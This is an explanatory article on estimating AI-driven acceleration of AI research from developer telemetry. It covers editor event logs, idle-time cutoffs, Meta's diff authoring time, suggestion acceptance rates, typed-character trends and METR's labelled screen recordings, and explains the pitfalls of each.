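# Measuring AI-driven acceleration of AI research from developer telemetry

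## What is being measured and why

Developer telemetry is the data that programming tools record automatically about how people use them. Most of it comes as an event log, a list of events, each with a time, a type and an identifier linking it to a person, session or task. For example, a code editor logs an event when a programmer accepts a line suggested by an AI system. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, running commands and editing files itself. Its transcript records its exchange with the person, including its actions and outputs. Telemetry also includes screen recordings and the histories in version control, the software that keeps successive versions of a program.

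AI companies and outside evaluators want to know how much AI speeds up AI research. Developer telemetry seems like a good source of evidence because much of this research is programming, and many of the records are collected anyway. However, logs can show how long a piece of work took with AI, but not how long it would have taken without it.

### How AI research is done

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if its training text contained fewer duplicate pages. Designing the experiment means writing and debugging the code that removes duplicates, and assembling the two datasets to compare. Running it means training a small model on each dataset, perhaps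 across several machines, and watching for signs of failure. Analysing the results means plotting graphs, arguing about whether the difference is real or noise, and using the conclusion to come up with the next idea.

Researchers interviewed in 2024 by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, described much the same loop and said that they come up with hypotheses quickly but take longer to implement them. The loop includes many kinds of work, and Epoch AI later listed more than sixty tasks in a frontier company's research. Telemetry covers these tasks unevenly. Editors and agents log coding in detail, but no tool records it when a researcher drops a bad idea while away from the computer.

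Experiments also need computing power (compute). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and compute as useful only together, because finding out which ideas are good requires both people to propose them and compute to test them.

How much AI speeds up AI research matters to forecasters because AI that helps people build better AI may then help them more. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Chan and colleagues think some speed-up is plausible but note that scarce compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could reduce it. To choose between these views, forecasters need an estimate of how strong the effect is now.

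Companies also need a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold at roughly twice the pace of progress before AI contributed much. The evidence on whether it has reached that threshold is mostly private. Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. A measure that outsiders could repeat, or at least check, would be useful.

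### Prompting, waiting, verifying and fixing

Working with AI takes human time of four kinds that barely existed before.

Prompting is the time a person spends telling the system what to do, including finding the files and background information it will need. On a screen, this looks like typing into a chat panel or, with older tools, writing a comment in the code to get a suggestion. The screen shows all of this except the thinking a person does before starting to type.

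Waiting starts when the developer sends a request and ends when they get something usable back. During this time, the screen shows a progress indicator or scrolling text, and the developer does not type.

Verifying means checking whether the output is right, which the person does by reading the changed lines and running the program and the tests. Fixing means repairing what was wrong, and it shows up as edits to lines the AI wrote or as a further instruction to the agent.

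All four categories have close equivalents in *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which lists what programmers do while using GitHub Copilot, then a tool that suggested code as people typed. Chan and colleagues propose software that would sort a researcher's screen activity into types, among them prompting AI, reviewing its output and debugging it. Their list omits waiting, although waiting matters a great deal to the arithmetic.

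Telling the four apart is harder than defining them. The Copilot log that Mozannar and colleagues describe recorded only when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed the alternatives. Checking and prompting happened between these events. Checking could also come after acceptance, because programmers sometimes accepted code unread so that they could see it with syntax highlighting, or see the next few lines, before judging it.

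Reading is the hardest activity to classify. Somebody looking at a file after an agent has finished may be checking for mistakes or learning how the program works in order to decide what to do next, and both look the same on screen. Not all such reading should be attributed to AI, because programmers read a great deal without it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a field study that followed 78 professionals for 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. Even people asked directly may not separate the two kinds of reading. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers rated "understanding and reviewing" code they had not written, as a single activity, as very or extremely demanding.

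Waiting and verifying are hard to tell apart in telemetry, because a person with the agent's output on screen might be following every step or looking at a phone. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which recorded ten developers using an agent, warns that window focus, cursor movement and scrolling do not prove attention, so time logged as monitoring may be too high and time logged as reading code too low. In AI research, a pause in typing may mean that the agent is working, or that an experiment is running which would have taken just as long if the researcher had written all the code by hand.

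Fixing overlaps with prompting when the fix is to tell the agent to try again. An analyst can count that time under either heading, but not both.

### The accounting

The four kinds of time, plus whatever the person still does by hand, add up to the attended time, meaning the time in which a person's attention is on the task:

attended time with AI = prompting + waiting + verifying + fixing + remaining manual work

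Speed uplift is how many times faster a person completes given tasks because AI is available. Its numerator is the counterfactual time, the time the same task would have taken the same person without AI:

speed uplift = counterfactual time / attended time

Suppose a task would take a programmer 120 minutes without AI. With AI, the programmer spends 10 minutes prompting, 25 verifying, 15 fixing and 30 on manual work, and the agent runs for 20 minutes. AI saves the programmer 40 minutes if they do other useful work while the agent runs, and 20 minutes if they wait for it.

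| | Programmer watches the agent | Programmer works on another task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting | 20 | 0 |
| Verifying | 25 | 25 |
| Fixing | 15 | 15 |
| Remaining manual work | 30 | 30 |
| Attended minutes | 100 | 80 |
| Speed uplift | 120 / 100 = 1.2x | 120 / 80 = 1.5x |

The task finishes after 100 minutes in both columns, and its logs are identical. Distinguishing the two cases would require a record of everything else the programmer did, and even that would miss a useful conversation in the corridor. The 1.5x figure also assumes that switching away and back takes no time or effort. If the programmer's attention were divided during the wait, the result would fall between the two columns' figures. For someone who runs several agents at once, the result can depend mostly on how waiting time is counted.

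By contrast, many mistakes in classifying time don't affect the measured uplift. If five minutes of verifying are counted as fixing, the total is still 100 minutes. The split matters when someone wants to know why the uplift is low, or whether people are still checking what the AI produces. Chan and colleagues want to track review time partly as a measure of human oversight, but less oversight can raise the measured uplift. A programmer who stops verifying altogether cuts the attended time in the first column to 75 minutes and raises the measured uplift to 1.6x, and the formula doesn't account for the bugs they miss.

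Some lost time has no obvious place in the sum. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, collected 67 substantive answers about what had lost them time with agents. Wrong or poor output came up in 49% of the answers, prompting and steering in 21% and verifying in 18%, which roughly fits the scheme. But 24% described friction such as setup, credentials, outages and quotas. These percentages are shares of answers and don't measure the minutes lost. The survey's question about hours saved also left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, which can be substantial. If a colleague needs 20 minutes longer to review the code in the example than to review a hand-written version, the team has spent 120 minutes and saved no time.

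The numerator, 120 minutes of unaided time, came from the description of the example, not from the log. If the unaided time had been 90 minutes, the first column would give 0.9x, a slowdown, and if it had been 200, the answer would be 2x. A more detailed event log would not narrow that range. Mozannar and colleagues had no comparison group working without Copilot, and suggested that later work could estimate the unaided time by switching it off. Asking the programmer is risky. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) recounts a 2025 trial in which developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. So an analyst must either get the unaided time from outside the log, through an experiment, a person's estimate or a language model's, or do without it and look for changes in how much work gets finished.

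### Faster tasks, more valuable work, faster progress

Even a reliable estimate of speed uplift would not be enough to determine the pace of AI progress. Three other quantities lie between the two, and people often confuse them with one another.

Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total output is because AI is available. It differs from speed uplift because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster, which economists would call substitution. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program), at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 8/6, or 1.33x. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without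 AI, an uplift of 12/8, or 1.5x. Both are valid measures of speed uplift, and the value uplift falls between them. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the value uplift is about 1.41x.

The gap between METR's three figures widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the figures become 1.67x for the old tasks, 2.24x for value and 3x for the new tasks. This ordering holds only for people who divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. METR accepts that misjudgement could reverse it.

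Telemetry gathered today includes tasks that developers take on because of AI, so a speedup calculated from it will tend to overstate the gain in value. METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which a person does only because AI has made it quick and which is worth much less than the time it appears to save. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* described much of their agent use as exploration, unfamiliar work or tasks they would otherwise have put off. In an update on its second trial, METR (2026) reported that some developers were choosing different tasks to suit what agents do well.

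In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported change in speed was 3x, while the median change in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x depending on the wording. These self-reports are probably too high, but speed is expected to rise more than value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a week having AI build a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. That alone puts the week's speed uplift at 3.9x, but the research is unlikely to have become nearly four times as valuable. Speed can also understate value when AI makes possible important work that nobody could have attempted before.

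Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's effective research output across all activities, including reading, thinking and meetings as well as coding. It counts only research output, so an engineer who rebuilds a company's billing system in half the time may show a large value uplift but no researcher uplift. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes serial uplift, in which AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything X times faster, from parallel uplift, in which it is as useful as having X times as many researchers. Cotra describes the serial form as a "time warp bubble" in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. A serial uplift is a stronger claim than a parallel uplift of the same size, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

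Coding speed only partly determines researcher uplift. Kwa considers half a reasonable guess for the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI makes coding three times faster and changes nothing else, what used to take a day takes two thirds of a day. The uplift is then 1.5x until researchers rearrange their day to take advantage of the faster coding.

Research acceleration is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress. It rises by less than researcher uplift because faster researchers still share the same limited compute. Under one set of assumptions that Kwa borrows, in which labour counts for slightly more than compute, a researcher uplift of 2.83x yields an acceleration of only about 1.77x. Cotra likewise argues that AI must speed up researchers by much more than 2x to double the pace of progress. Progress also depends on more than researchers' working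 time. METR regards even a perfect measure of value uplift as a proxy, because companies can reorganise around AI and agents can contribute research on which no person spends any attended time.

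## Event logs from code editors

An editor's log contains timestamps of events but no durations, so an analyst has to infer attended time. This means deciding which events belong together, how much of the time between them was work, and what kind of work it was.

### What editors record

*CodeWatcher* (Basha, Ribeiro et al., 2025) describes a plugin for Visual Studio Code that records eight types of event. It logs when a programmer opens or leaves a file, switches away from the editor or back to it, copies, pastes, or adds or removes text. Each event has a timestamp in milliseconds and, where relevant, the text and the line it appeared on. The plugin ignores ordinary typing and logs an insertion only if more than three characters arrive at once, either from an AI suggestion or from outside the editor. The log is therefore useful for identifying which code came from AI, but much less useful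 for measuring how long somebody spent writing the rest.

To test how accurately the plugin logged events, two people carried out 150 trials and compared what they had done with what reached the server. The plugin recorded insertions and deletions without error, but 13% of the focus switches it logged were wrong. The team also used the log to label each line of three developers' finished code by its similarity to text the AI had inserted. Lines at least 95% similar counted as written by AI, lines below 80% as written by the developer, and lines in between as written by AI and then modified. By this method, AI wrote 68% of the lines, the developers wrote 25%, and the remaining 7% were AI-written and then modified. These shares are rough, because the labels had a precision of 77% and a recall of only 41.5%.

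Commercial time trackers record less detail. According to WakaTime's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its plugins send a "heartbeat" when a programmer switches files or saves one, and every two minutes during continuous typing. The heartbeat now includes separate counts of lines added by people and by AI tools. Other loggers also record test runs, their results, and commits (the versions a programmer saves in version control).

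### Sessions, gaps and idle cutoffs

The next step is to group events into sessions. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) followed 2,443 programmers over two and a half years, mostly with a plugin called WatchDog. It defined a session as the time from when a programmer opened the editor until they closed it or the computer went to sleep. Such a session can last all day and include long breaks, so the analyst also needs an idle cutoff, which is the longest gap between two events that still counts as working time.

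Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a change to a program, and the log shows five events:

| Minute | Event | Minutes since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer sends the request | |
| 2 | Developer accepts the AI's change | 2 |
| 9 | Developer edits one line | 7 |
| 10 | Developer runs the tests | 1 |
| 31 | Developer commits the change | 21 |

With a 5-minute cutoff, only the gaps of two minutes and one minute count, so the estimated working time is 3 minutes. A 10-minute cutoff adds the 7-minute gap, for a total of 10 minutes. A 30-minute cutoff counts every gap, for a total of 31 minutes. The log doesn't record whether the developer spent the last 21 minutes reading the change or taking a break.

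The figures above exclude gaps longer than the cutoff. An analyst could instead count each of these gaps as the length of the cutoff, on the theory that people usually keep working for a while after their last keystroke. With a 5-minute cutoff, this rule gives 2 + 5 + 1 + 5 = 13 minutes instead of 3.

There is no agreed cutoff. WatchDog used 16 seconds, and its makers described about 15 seconds as standard for similar research plugins. A 16-second cutoff would give no working time for the five events above, though a real WatchDog log would also contain scrolling and keystrokes. WakaTime's default is 15 minutes. In its example, a person types for two minutes, stops for 13 and types for one more, which counts as 3 minutes of coding with a 10-minute cutoff and 16 minutes with the default. Another tracker's documentation, Antenna's *Code Time*, gives two measures, one that allows 15 minutes without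 any activity in the editor and one that allows 10 minutes without typing.

These choices reflect how people plan to use the numbers. WatchDog's makers wanted to separate brief bursts of reading and typing. In *When is time tracking too accurate?*, WakaTime advises freelancers to set the cutoff slightly shorter than their lunch break, for example at 30 minutes, so that the total includes billable meetings and reading. Neither cutoff was chosen to measure how long a task took.

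Evidence on which inactivity cutoff is right comes mainly from students. *Accurate Estimation of Time-on-Task While Programming* (Hart, 2023) found that, in at least one setting, 5 minutes without activity was a reasonable sign that a student had stopped working. This may not hold for a professional reading a thousand lines of an agent's output. The log's level of detail also matters. *Fine-Grained Versus Coarse-Grained Data for Estimating Time-on-Task in Learning Programming* reports only a weak to moderate correlation between time-on-task estimates from detailed logs and those from coarse logs.

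*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of AI coding assistants, found that 84 of the 128 organisational and process measures in the literature were measures of time. The studies defined even task completion time so differently that a reader can usually compare only the direction of their results.

### Why a short cutoff deletes checking

Someone writing code by hand produces an event every few seconds, so almost any idle cutoff counts that time as work, but someone checking an AI system's code may produce no events for ten minutes. According to WakaTime's documentation, reading or scrolling in some editors triggers a heartbeat only if the programmer moves the cursor, clicks in the file or switches to another file. CodeWatcher records eight types of event, but scrolling is not one of them. Waiting for an AI system to finish may also produce no events.

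The errors therefore mostly affect the time that AI adds. In the earlier example, a task takes 120 minutes without AI and 100 attended minutes with it, including a 20-minute stretch of waiting and a 25-minute stretch of verifying. If the editor logs no events during either stretch, a 15-minute cutoff removes both and leaves 55 minutes. The measured speed uplift is then 120/55, or about 2.2x, while the true uplift is 1.2x.

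Applying the same cutoff to work done without AI reduces the bias, because people also read without producing events when they program by hand. But it removes the bias only if these silent periods take up the same share of the time in both cases. If 30 of the 120 unaided minutes were silent, the log would show 90 minutes without AI and 55 with it, an uplift of about 1.6x, which is still too high.

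A long cutoff instead overestimates working time. It includes time spent checking code, but also coffee breaks and the whole of an agent's run, even if the programmer spent that time on something else. As agents run for longer, it becomes harder to tell from a gap's length whether the programmer was waiting for the agent or at lunch.

An analyst with raw events can easily test how much the choice of cutoff matters by repeating the calculation at 1, 5, 15 and 30 minutes. If the estimated effect of AI changes from a speedup to a slowdown across these cutoffs, the log alone isn't enough to determine which is right. WatchDog grouped events into intervals on the programmer's own computer, so nobody could undo its 16-second rule later. FeedBag++, a second plugin in the same study, uploaded the raw events and left the grouping until afterwards.

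### Assigning time to an activity

WatchDog uses rules to label stretches of time by activity. A reading interval begins when a programmer opens a file and looks at it, and each scroll extends the interval. Typing ends the reading interval and begins a typing interval, so the two never overlap. Either one ends when the programmer switches to another application, or after 16 seconds without an event. Each test run has its own interval, recorded with its result and duration. Adding up the intervals gives the minutes spent reading, typing and testing.

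Using these rules, the study found that developers spent about a quarter of their time on tests, though they had thought it was half. The labels work well here because the software can recognise a test file from its name and contents. Recognising when someone is checking AI output is much harder. An analyst could count any reading in the five minutes after an accepted suggestion as verifying, but that rule would also count a programmer who accepts a suggestion and then looks up something unrelated. To check such a rule, somebody has to watch recordings or ask programmers to label what they were doing.

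### Diff authoring time at Meta

Measuring AI's effect also requires linking working time to specific tasks. Beller later worked on a way to do this at Meta. *What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines diff authoring time as the active working time spent on one "diff", Meta's term for a proposed code change.

Software on the engineer's computer records which application is in front and whether anyone is using the mouse or keyboard, and version control records each commit. The algorithm assigns each stretch of editor activity to the next commit, because code written between two commits ends up in the later one. Suppose an engineer works from 9:00 to 9:40, commits, takes a break until 10:00, works until 10:30 and commits again. If both commits belong to the same diff, its authoring time is 70 minutes.

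The algorithm doesn't count time at a whiteboard or work that never reaches a commit. For coding tools with no link to version control, it adds activity from the few minutes before a matched stretch if the tool is on a staff-vetted list. It assigns each second to at most one diff, so an engineer's daily total can't exceed 24 hours. Beller and colleagues consider the result a lower bound on the time a diff took.

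The researchers checked this measure of time spent per diff more thoroughly than most makers of such measures do. They recorded engineers' screens from start to finish for about 20 diffs and compared the footage with the computed time second by second. The two differed by 5% or less on average. Where they disagreed, the software was often right, because human annotators lost track when engineers switched windows several times in a few seconds. The researchers also asked engineers how long they had spent on a diff just after they finished it. Across 968 diffs, the answers were slightly higher than the computed times, as expected if the measure is a lower bound. The method produced a time for more than 95% of eligible diffs.

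The 5% figure may slightly overstate the log's accuracy, because the team also used the recordings to adjust the inactivity cutoff and other settings. Still, the result is good evidence that an editor log can measure active time at a keyboard when a company controls the editor, the operating system and version control, which few outside researchers do.

Beller and colleagues also show what is needed to measure time saved as well as time spent. In one experiment, Meta changed a testing tool to catch a common type of mistake earlier. Staff converted a random half of the places in the code that they could convert automatically, then compared about 10,000 diffs by which files they touched. Diffs in converted files took about 14% less time than those in unconverted files, a comparison that logs from the converted files alone could not have provided.

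Another project let engineers write code once for several apps. The team had no such comparison for it, so they constructed one. In their example, an engineer spends one hour on a change that works in two iPhone apps and two Android apps. Similar changes for a single app take 0.9 hours on iPhone and 0.6 on Android, so four separate versions would have taken 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 = 3 hours, and sharing the code saved two hours. This assumes the engineer would have written all four versions separately, which may not be true. The same problem arises with tasks that people take on only because of AI.

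The paper reports no separate validation for work done with coding agents, and several of the method's assumptions hold less well for such work. If an engineer steers an agent for an hour and then abandons the task, there is no commit, so the method doesn't count the hour. If the agent runs in a terminal outside the editor, the algorithm may pick up only the last few minutes of supervision. Beller and colleagues acknowledge that changes pasted in from an unsupported editor get an artificially low time, and an agent's changes could have the same problem. They also expected that slow agents might at first raise authoring time, but whether the method counts time spent waiting depends on whether the engineer keeps using the computer and which diff they are working on meanwhile.

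### Suggestion acceptance rates

When AI coding tools mainly completed code as people typed, analysts often used the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accepted, instead of minutes. It was easy to compute, and because an accepted suggestion saved some typing, a higher rate presumably meant a more useful tool and more productive users. The rates were never very high. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) cites a deployment at ZoomInfo in which developers accepted around a third of GitHub Copilot's suggestions.

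One experiment shows how loosely the acceptance rate for code suggestions is tied to productivity, since the rate can rise without the suggestions getting any better. A filter used typing speed, pauses and similar signals to predict whether a programmer was likely to accept a suggestion. If not, the tool made no suggestion. Over four months, with nine regular users, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, while requests to the language model fell by about 35%.

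Before the change, programmers accepted about 18.4 of every 100 suggestions. If the filter had removed 35 of every 100, all of them suggestions that nobody would have accepted, the rate would have risen to 18.4/65, or 28%, without saving any more keystrokes. The rest of the increase must have come from something else, perhaps different tasks or users getting used to the tool, which the study couldn't rule out because it compared two periods without a control group. Fewer interruptions may well have helped the programmers, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure that.

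Al Awad and colleagues counted a suggestion as rejected if the programmer asked for another one or did nothing for 30 seconds. Under this rule, a suggestion that a programmer studied for 40 seconds and then used could be counted as rejected.

Acceptance was also a poor guide to whether programmers kept the code, partly because they sometimes accepted it before reading it. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the coding assistant Ansible Lightspeed in which users later deleted about 18% of the suggestions they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%. A log that ends at acceptance omits the work of deleting and rewriting that code.

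Now that agents write much of the code, the acceptance rate has lost most of what meaning it had. An agent may edit dozens of files before anyone looks at them. The developer may never explicitly accept the changes, or may accept 500 lines with a single click. If the developer lets the agent make changes without asking, a log could show a 100% acceptance rate for code that the developer throws away an hour later. Decisions to keep or discard code are easier to find in the agent's transcript.

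### Typed characters

In the longest study of editor logs in this area, Sergeyuk and colleagues counted actions recorded on 800 devices between October 2022 and October 2024. The logs came from JetBrains, which makes code editors. Half the devices belonged to people who used the company's AI assistant at least once every month from April to October 2024, and the rest to people who had never used it. The researchers totaled the roughly 152 million logged events by device and month, then fitted a trend to each group.

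| Monthly count per device | Trend for AI users | Trend for non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 a month | +75 a month |
| Deletions | +102 a month | +7.6 a month |
| Debugging sessions started | no significant trend | −0.46 a month |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 a month | +0.4 a month |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 a month | −7.6 a month |

Based on the trend, AI users typed roughly 13,500 more characters a month at the end of the two years than at the start. Sergeyuk and colleagues use typed characters as a stand-in for productivity, but acknowledge that this measures only writing code and leaves out debugging, design and collaboration.

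Typing is an input, and a good AI tool should reduce how much of it a given program requires. A developer who gets an agent to write a whole module may type almost nothing in the editor, while one who spends the afternoon rewriting bad suggestions will type a lot. The AI users' deletions also rose, by about one for every six additional characters, compared with one for every ten among non-users. This could mean that they were correcting AI output or experimenting more. The amount of code is also a poor measure of its value, since a one-line fix can take longer and matter more than a new file. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) rejects the amount of generated code as a measure of success and prefers lead time, defects and maintainability.

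Counting minutes of coding is better than counting characters, but AI changes how to interpret the result. *Mind the Gap* (2020), a five-week study at Microsoft, found that coding time was the process measure most closely related to how productive developers felt, and Microsoft began looking into ways to increase it. With AI, less coding time can be a good sign. Sergeyuk and colleagues surveyed 62 developers who used AI; 82% thought it had raised their productivity, and 57% thought they now spent less time coding.

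The same survey suggests that people notice some changes in their work more than others. About half of the respondents saw no change in how often they edited their code or switched context, although the logs show that AI users' deletions and window switches both increased. The comparison is loose because the respondents came from a separate research panel, nobody could match them with the anonymous devices, and they gave impressions of a year or more of work, while the logs provide monthly counts. One respondent who had given up on AI complained of wasting time on writing prompts. A character count would include prompts written as code comments in output but miss those typed into a browser.

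### Comparing AI users with non-users

Sergeyuk and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap between 587 and 75 characters a month, and several features of the comparison count against that interpretation.

The AI users were early adopters, who may have had more programming to do, more experience or more enthusiasm than the other users. They were also more active in the editor overall. This difference in activity affects the trends as well as the levels, because the study measured growth in characters, not percentages. If one person types 100,000 characters a month and another types 20,000, 1% growth adds 1,000 characters for the first and 200 for the second.

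The sampling rule could also have produced some of the gap. AI users were included only if they had opened the editor in each of the last seven months. Non-users needed activity only in October 2022 and October 2024, and the researchers recorded a zero for any month without activity. A non-user who spent the summer of 2024 on other work would therefore lower that group's trend, while an AI user who did the same would have been left out of the study. This would make AI users' activity appear to grow faster even if the assistant had no effect.

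Another problem is that people who had never tried JetBrains' assistant counted as non-users, even if they used ChatGPT in a browser or a rival assistant. If AI does change how people work, including these people in the comparison group would make the two groups look more alike, which could hide a real effect.

A better analysis of the same logs would align each developer's record on the date they started using AI and compare the months before with the months after. This would remove the effect of stable differences between developers, such as experience, but not the effect of other changes that happen when they adopt the tool. For example, a developer who starts a new project in March may install an AI assistant that month and also type far more, because new projects begin with a lot of new code.

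## Screen recordings and labelled activities

A screen recording fills many of the gaps in an editor log because it also captures the browser, the terminal and the chat window. It shows what a programmer had on screen during a ten-minute pause. But the recording has no activity labels, so someone has to watch it and decide what the programmer was doing.

### Turning a recording into a time budget

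An analyst first chooses which activities to distinguish. A labeller then watches the recording and marks when each activity starts and ends. The total minutes for each activity form a time budget.

A recording of the 31 minutes in the earlier example of an editor log might get these labels:

| Minutes | On screen | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | AI system writes the change | Waiting |
| 2–9 | Developer scrolls through the new code | Verifying |
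| 9–10 | Developer edits one line | Fixing |
| 10–13 | Tests run and developer reads the results | Verifying |
| 13–22 | Developer reads the changed files again | Verifying |
| 22–31 | Nothing moves until the commit | Unclear |

The recording shows 19 minutes of verifying, 2 of waiting, 1 of fixing and 9 of unclear activity. With a 5-minute idle cutoff, the log showed only 3 minutes of work in total. The recording accounts for most of the time missing from the log, but it can't show whether the developer spent the 9 unclear minutes thinking about the change or taking a break.

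Two people who label the same video will sometimes disagree, so a careful study has them label some recordings independently and compares the results. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose manual coding fills 80% of a recording and work with AI fills the rest. Two labellers who assigned those labels at random, in the same proportions, would still agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

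kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the real labellers agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Disagreements of a few seconds about when an interval starts matter little for a time budget, because the early and late errors mostly cancel out in the totals. But if all the labellers mistake checking AI output for ordinary reading, the totals will be wrong even though the labellers agree.

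### The recordings from METR's trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised METR trial mentioned earlier, in which developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They usually recorded their screens, and METR paid people who could program to label some of the recordings to within about ten seconds.

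Labellers worked through 128 screen recordings totalling 143 hours, the figures that Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted in an early account. The analysis of how developers spent their time uses only 74 of these, totalling 84 hours. The researchers dropped recordings in which a developer broke the rules on AI use, recordings that were faulty for more than 10% of their length, and recordings whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. Developers could use AI in 44 of the remaining 74 recordings, but not in the other 30.

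The 74 recordings come mostly from shorter tasks. They average 68 minutes, while tasks in the whole trial averaged two hours. This is because METR started labelling early and took the shorter recordings first, to finish as many as possible. Developers also often didn't record small changes they made after a colleague's review. The 20% rule may have removed some sessions with long interruptions, which would make the remaining ones show less idle time than usual.

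The labellers sorted time into eight broad categories: writing code, testing and debugging, reading or searching for information, managing version control and the programming environment, prompting AI, waiting for AI, reviewing AI output, and being idle or doing something else. They split these further into 27 narrower labels. One was for cleaning up AI-written code that the developer mostly kept. Another was for output the developer accepted and didn't later discard, which a labeller can check by watching the rest of the video.

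When developers were allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for it, and some more on prompting. In a recording of average length, that would be roughly 6 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 3 minutes of waiting. These averages include the roughly 16% of recordings in which developers were allowed to use AI but never prompted it, so the shares of time spent on these AI-related activities were probably a little higher in the recordings where they did.

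The 9% also underestimates the total amount of verifying, because running tests counted as testing even when the developer ran them to check AI-written code. A rule for mixed activity may have lowered the figure further. Labellers were told to count a stretch as writing if writing took up more than half of it, and to label reading separately only if it lasted around 30 seconds or more. A developer who glanced at the AI's code for ten seconds between edits would therefore be labelled as writing throughout.

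Becker and colleagues publish no measure of agreement between labellers, so readers can't tell how often two of them would have labelled the same minute differently. METR did give labellers a reason to be careful. It planned to check one submission in ten and offered a $250 bonus to labellers whose timings came close to its own.

### Shares and minutes

An activity's share of the time can fall while the minutes spent on it rise, if the whole task takes longer. Suppose a developer takes 100 minutes to complete a task without AI and spends 20 of them reading code. With AI, the task takes 119 minutes and reading takes up 18% of them, or about 21 minutes. A chart of percentages would show reading falling from 20% to 18%, which could be mistaken for a reduction in the time spent on it.

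Speed uplift depends on minutes, because they add up to the attended time. If the labelled recordings were typical, the trial's 119 minutes would include about 5 minutes of waiting. An AI system that responded instantly would have cut the total to about 114 minutes, still longer than the work took without AI. So slow responses alone probably don't explain the slowdown.

The average of programmers' individual shares can differ from the share of their combined time. If one programmer spends 10 minutes of a 20-minute session verifying and another spends 10 minutes of a 100-minute session, their average share is 30%, but verifying took up only 17% of their combined time. The average share describes a typical session, and the share of combined time is the one to use for estimating total hours.

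### Idle time

The recordings also showed a somewhat higher share of idle time when developers could use AI, possibly because they got distracted while waiting for it. One developer in the trial reported spending time on Twitter while the AI worked, although another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. A participant later wrote that they would get distracted while waiting and stay away for much longer than the AI needed. If this was common, the 4% figure understates the time lost to waiting, because some of the idle time should be included.

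A still screen could also mean that the developer was thinking about what the AI had written. METR had separate labels for thinking about the next step and being away from the computer, but a labeller who sees only the screen often has to guess which applies.

The way developers use agents has made labelling harder. In its February 2026 update on a later trial, METR reported that some developers found it difficult to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. A recording would show the unrelated work, which could help separate the two tasks. But labellers would have to record the task as well as the activity for each minute, and a developer who is reading one agent's output may be thinking about another's.

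In early 2025, when working patterns were simpler, recordings were a useful check on the times developers reported. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on video length and 24% based on the developers' reported times.

### Programmers who label their own sessions

Another way to identify thinking is to ask the programmer. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers complete a task with GitHub Copilot, then watch their own recordings and label them using a fixed set of 12 states called CUPS (CodeRec User Programming States). An outside observer could not see some of these states, such as thinking about new code to write.

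The programmers worked for the same large organisation. They included software engineers, researchers and interns, and 11 of them had never used Copilot. Each had up to 20 minutes to do one of eight set tasks, such as writing tests or training a simple machine learning model, and the average time taken was about 12 minutes. They labelled their recordings within minutes of finishing, while they could still remember what they had been thinking.

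Copilot's log set the start and end of each interval, so participants had to give one label to everything they did between two events. They assigned 3,137 labels, about one for every five seconds of work. At that rate, the 84 hours of recordings that METR analysed would need around 60,000 labels. Labelling in this much detail is practical for a short laboratory session but not for a month of work.

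| Activity in the CUPS study | Average share of session |
|---|---|
| Verifying a suggestion | 22.4% |
| Editing the last accepted suggestion | 11.9% |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 4.2% |
| Writing prompts, or accepting code to check later | 13.0% |
| Writing new functionality | 14.1% |
| Everything else, including debugging, documentation and planning | 34.4% |

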